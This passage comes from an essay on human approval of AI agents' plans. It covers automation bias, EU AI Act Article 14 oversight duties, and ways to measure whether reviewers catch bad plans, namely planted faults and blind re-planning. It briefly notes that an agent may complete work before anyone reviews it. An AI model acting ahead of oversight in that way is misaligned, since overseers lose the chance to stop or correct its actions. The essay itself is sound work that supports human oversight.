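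A more hopeful difference is that alternatives are now easier to produce. The Testbed could display at most four routes, and a pilot needed several minutes to draw one. An agent can write ten plans or a critique of its own plan for very little money. The main limit is now the reviewer's attention, so ten plans are useful only if they differ in ways that matter and the reviewer can see how.

The consequences of approving a bad plan also differ. Developers can often undo a change or test it on a copy first, so a quick approval may do little harm. A crew cannot undo a flight into a storm, but it is on board and can turn back when the weather looks wrong, while an agent may finish the work before anyone looks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the user of an agent has to oversee it while also trying to get their own work done. Each objection therefore delays the work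 they asked for.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

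High-risk uses include many systems for hiring, credit and education. A coding agent that adds features to a website would not normally count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants probably would.

Awareness alone did not protect the students in Skitka's experiment or the Testbed's own designers. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Its requirement for effective oversight could support testing overseers against such a minimum, but a company might also try to comply by providing a training course, a warning and a stop button.

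For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the article also generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If they do work separately, their checks have some of the independence that a single reviewer of a finished plan lacks, but they still start from the computer's match.

An amendment postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Regulators and companies could use the delay to measure whether their overseers catch errors.

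### How to measure whether approval works

The most direct measure is the catch rate, the share of bad plans that reviewers reject. Measuring it on real plans is slow. If 2 percent are bad, 1,000 plans contain about 20 bad ones, and someone would have to find all of them, including any that everyone has missed so far.

An organisation can test its reviewers faster by planting a known fault in a small random share of plans and recording whether the reviewer objects, while preventing the agent from acting on those plans. Twenty planted faults are enough for a rough answer. A team that misses 10 percent of faults will miss four or fewer of the twenty in about 96 percent of such tests, compared with only about 5 percent for a team that misses 40 percent.

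Faults planted in plans to test reviewers need to resemble real ones. Mistyped file names would make reviewers look better than they are, because it matters more whether they catch omissions and wrong assumptions. Reviewers should know that such tests occur, but not when. The organisation also has to record how often reviewers reject good plans.

Testing reviewers with planted faults can itself make them more alert for a while. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. These samples are small, but telling reviewers that they missed a fault might inflate their results on a test that follows immediately, and occasional planted faults probably won't keep them vigilant for long.

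A more basic limit of planted faults is that testers can plant only the kinds they have thought of. Blind re-planning can reveal others. For a random sample of tasks, perhaps one in 100, a qualified person makes a plan without seeing the agent's. A third person then compares the two plans without knowing which is which. The comparison can show that the human planner allowed for something that the agent and its reviewer both missed.

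Two good planners can disagree, so a difference between the human's plan and the computer's doesn't prove an error, and the human's plan will sometimes be the worse one. Blind re-planning takes a lot of work, but it only has to be done on a small sample, and it keeps some people in practice at planning without the computer.

An organisation could isolate the effect of seeing the agent's plan first by randomly assigning some reviewers to outline their own approach before they see it. If both groups reviewed plans with the same planted faults, the difference in their catch rates would be the share of faults people miss because they saw the plan first. That measurement could replace the invented change from 10 to 40 percent.
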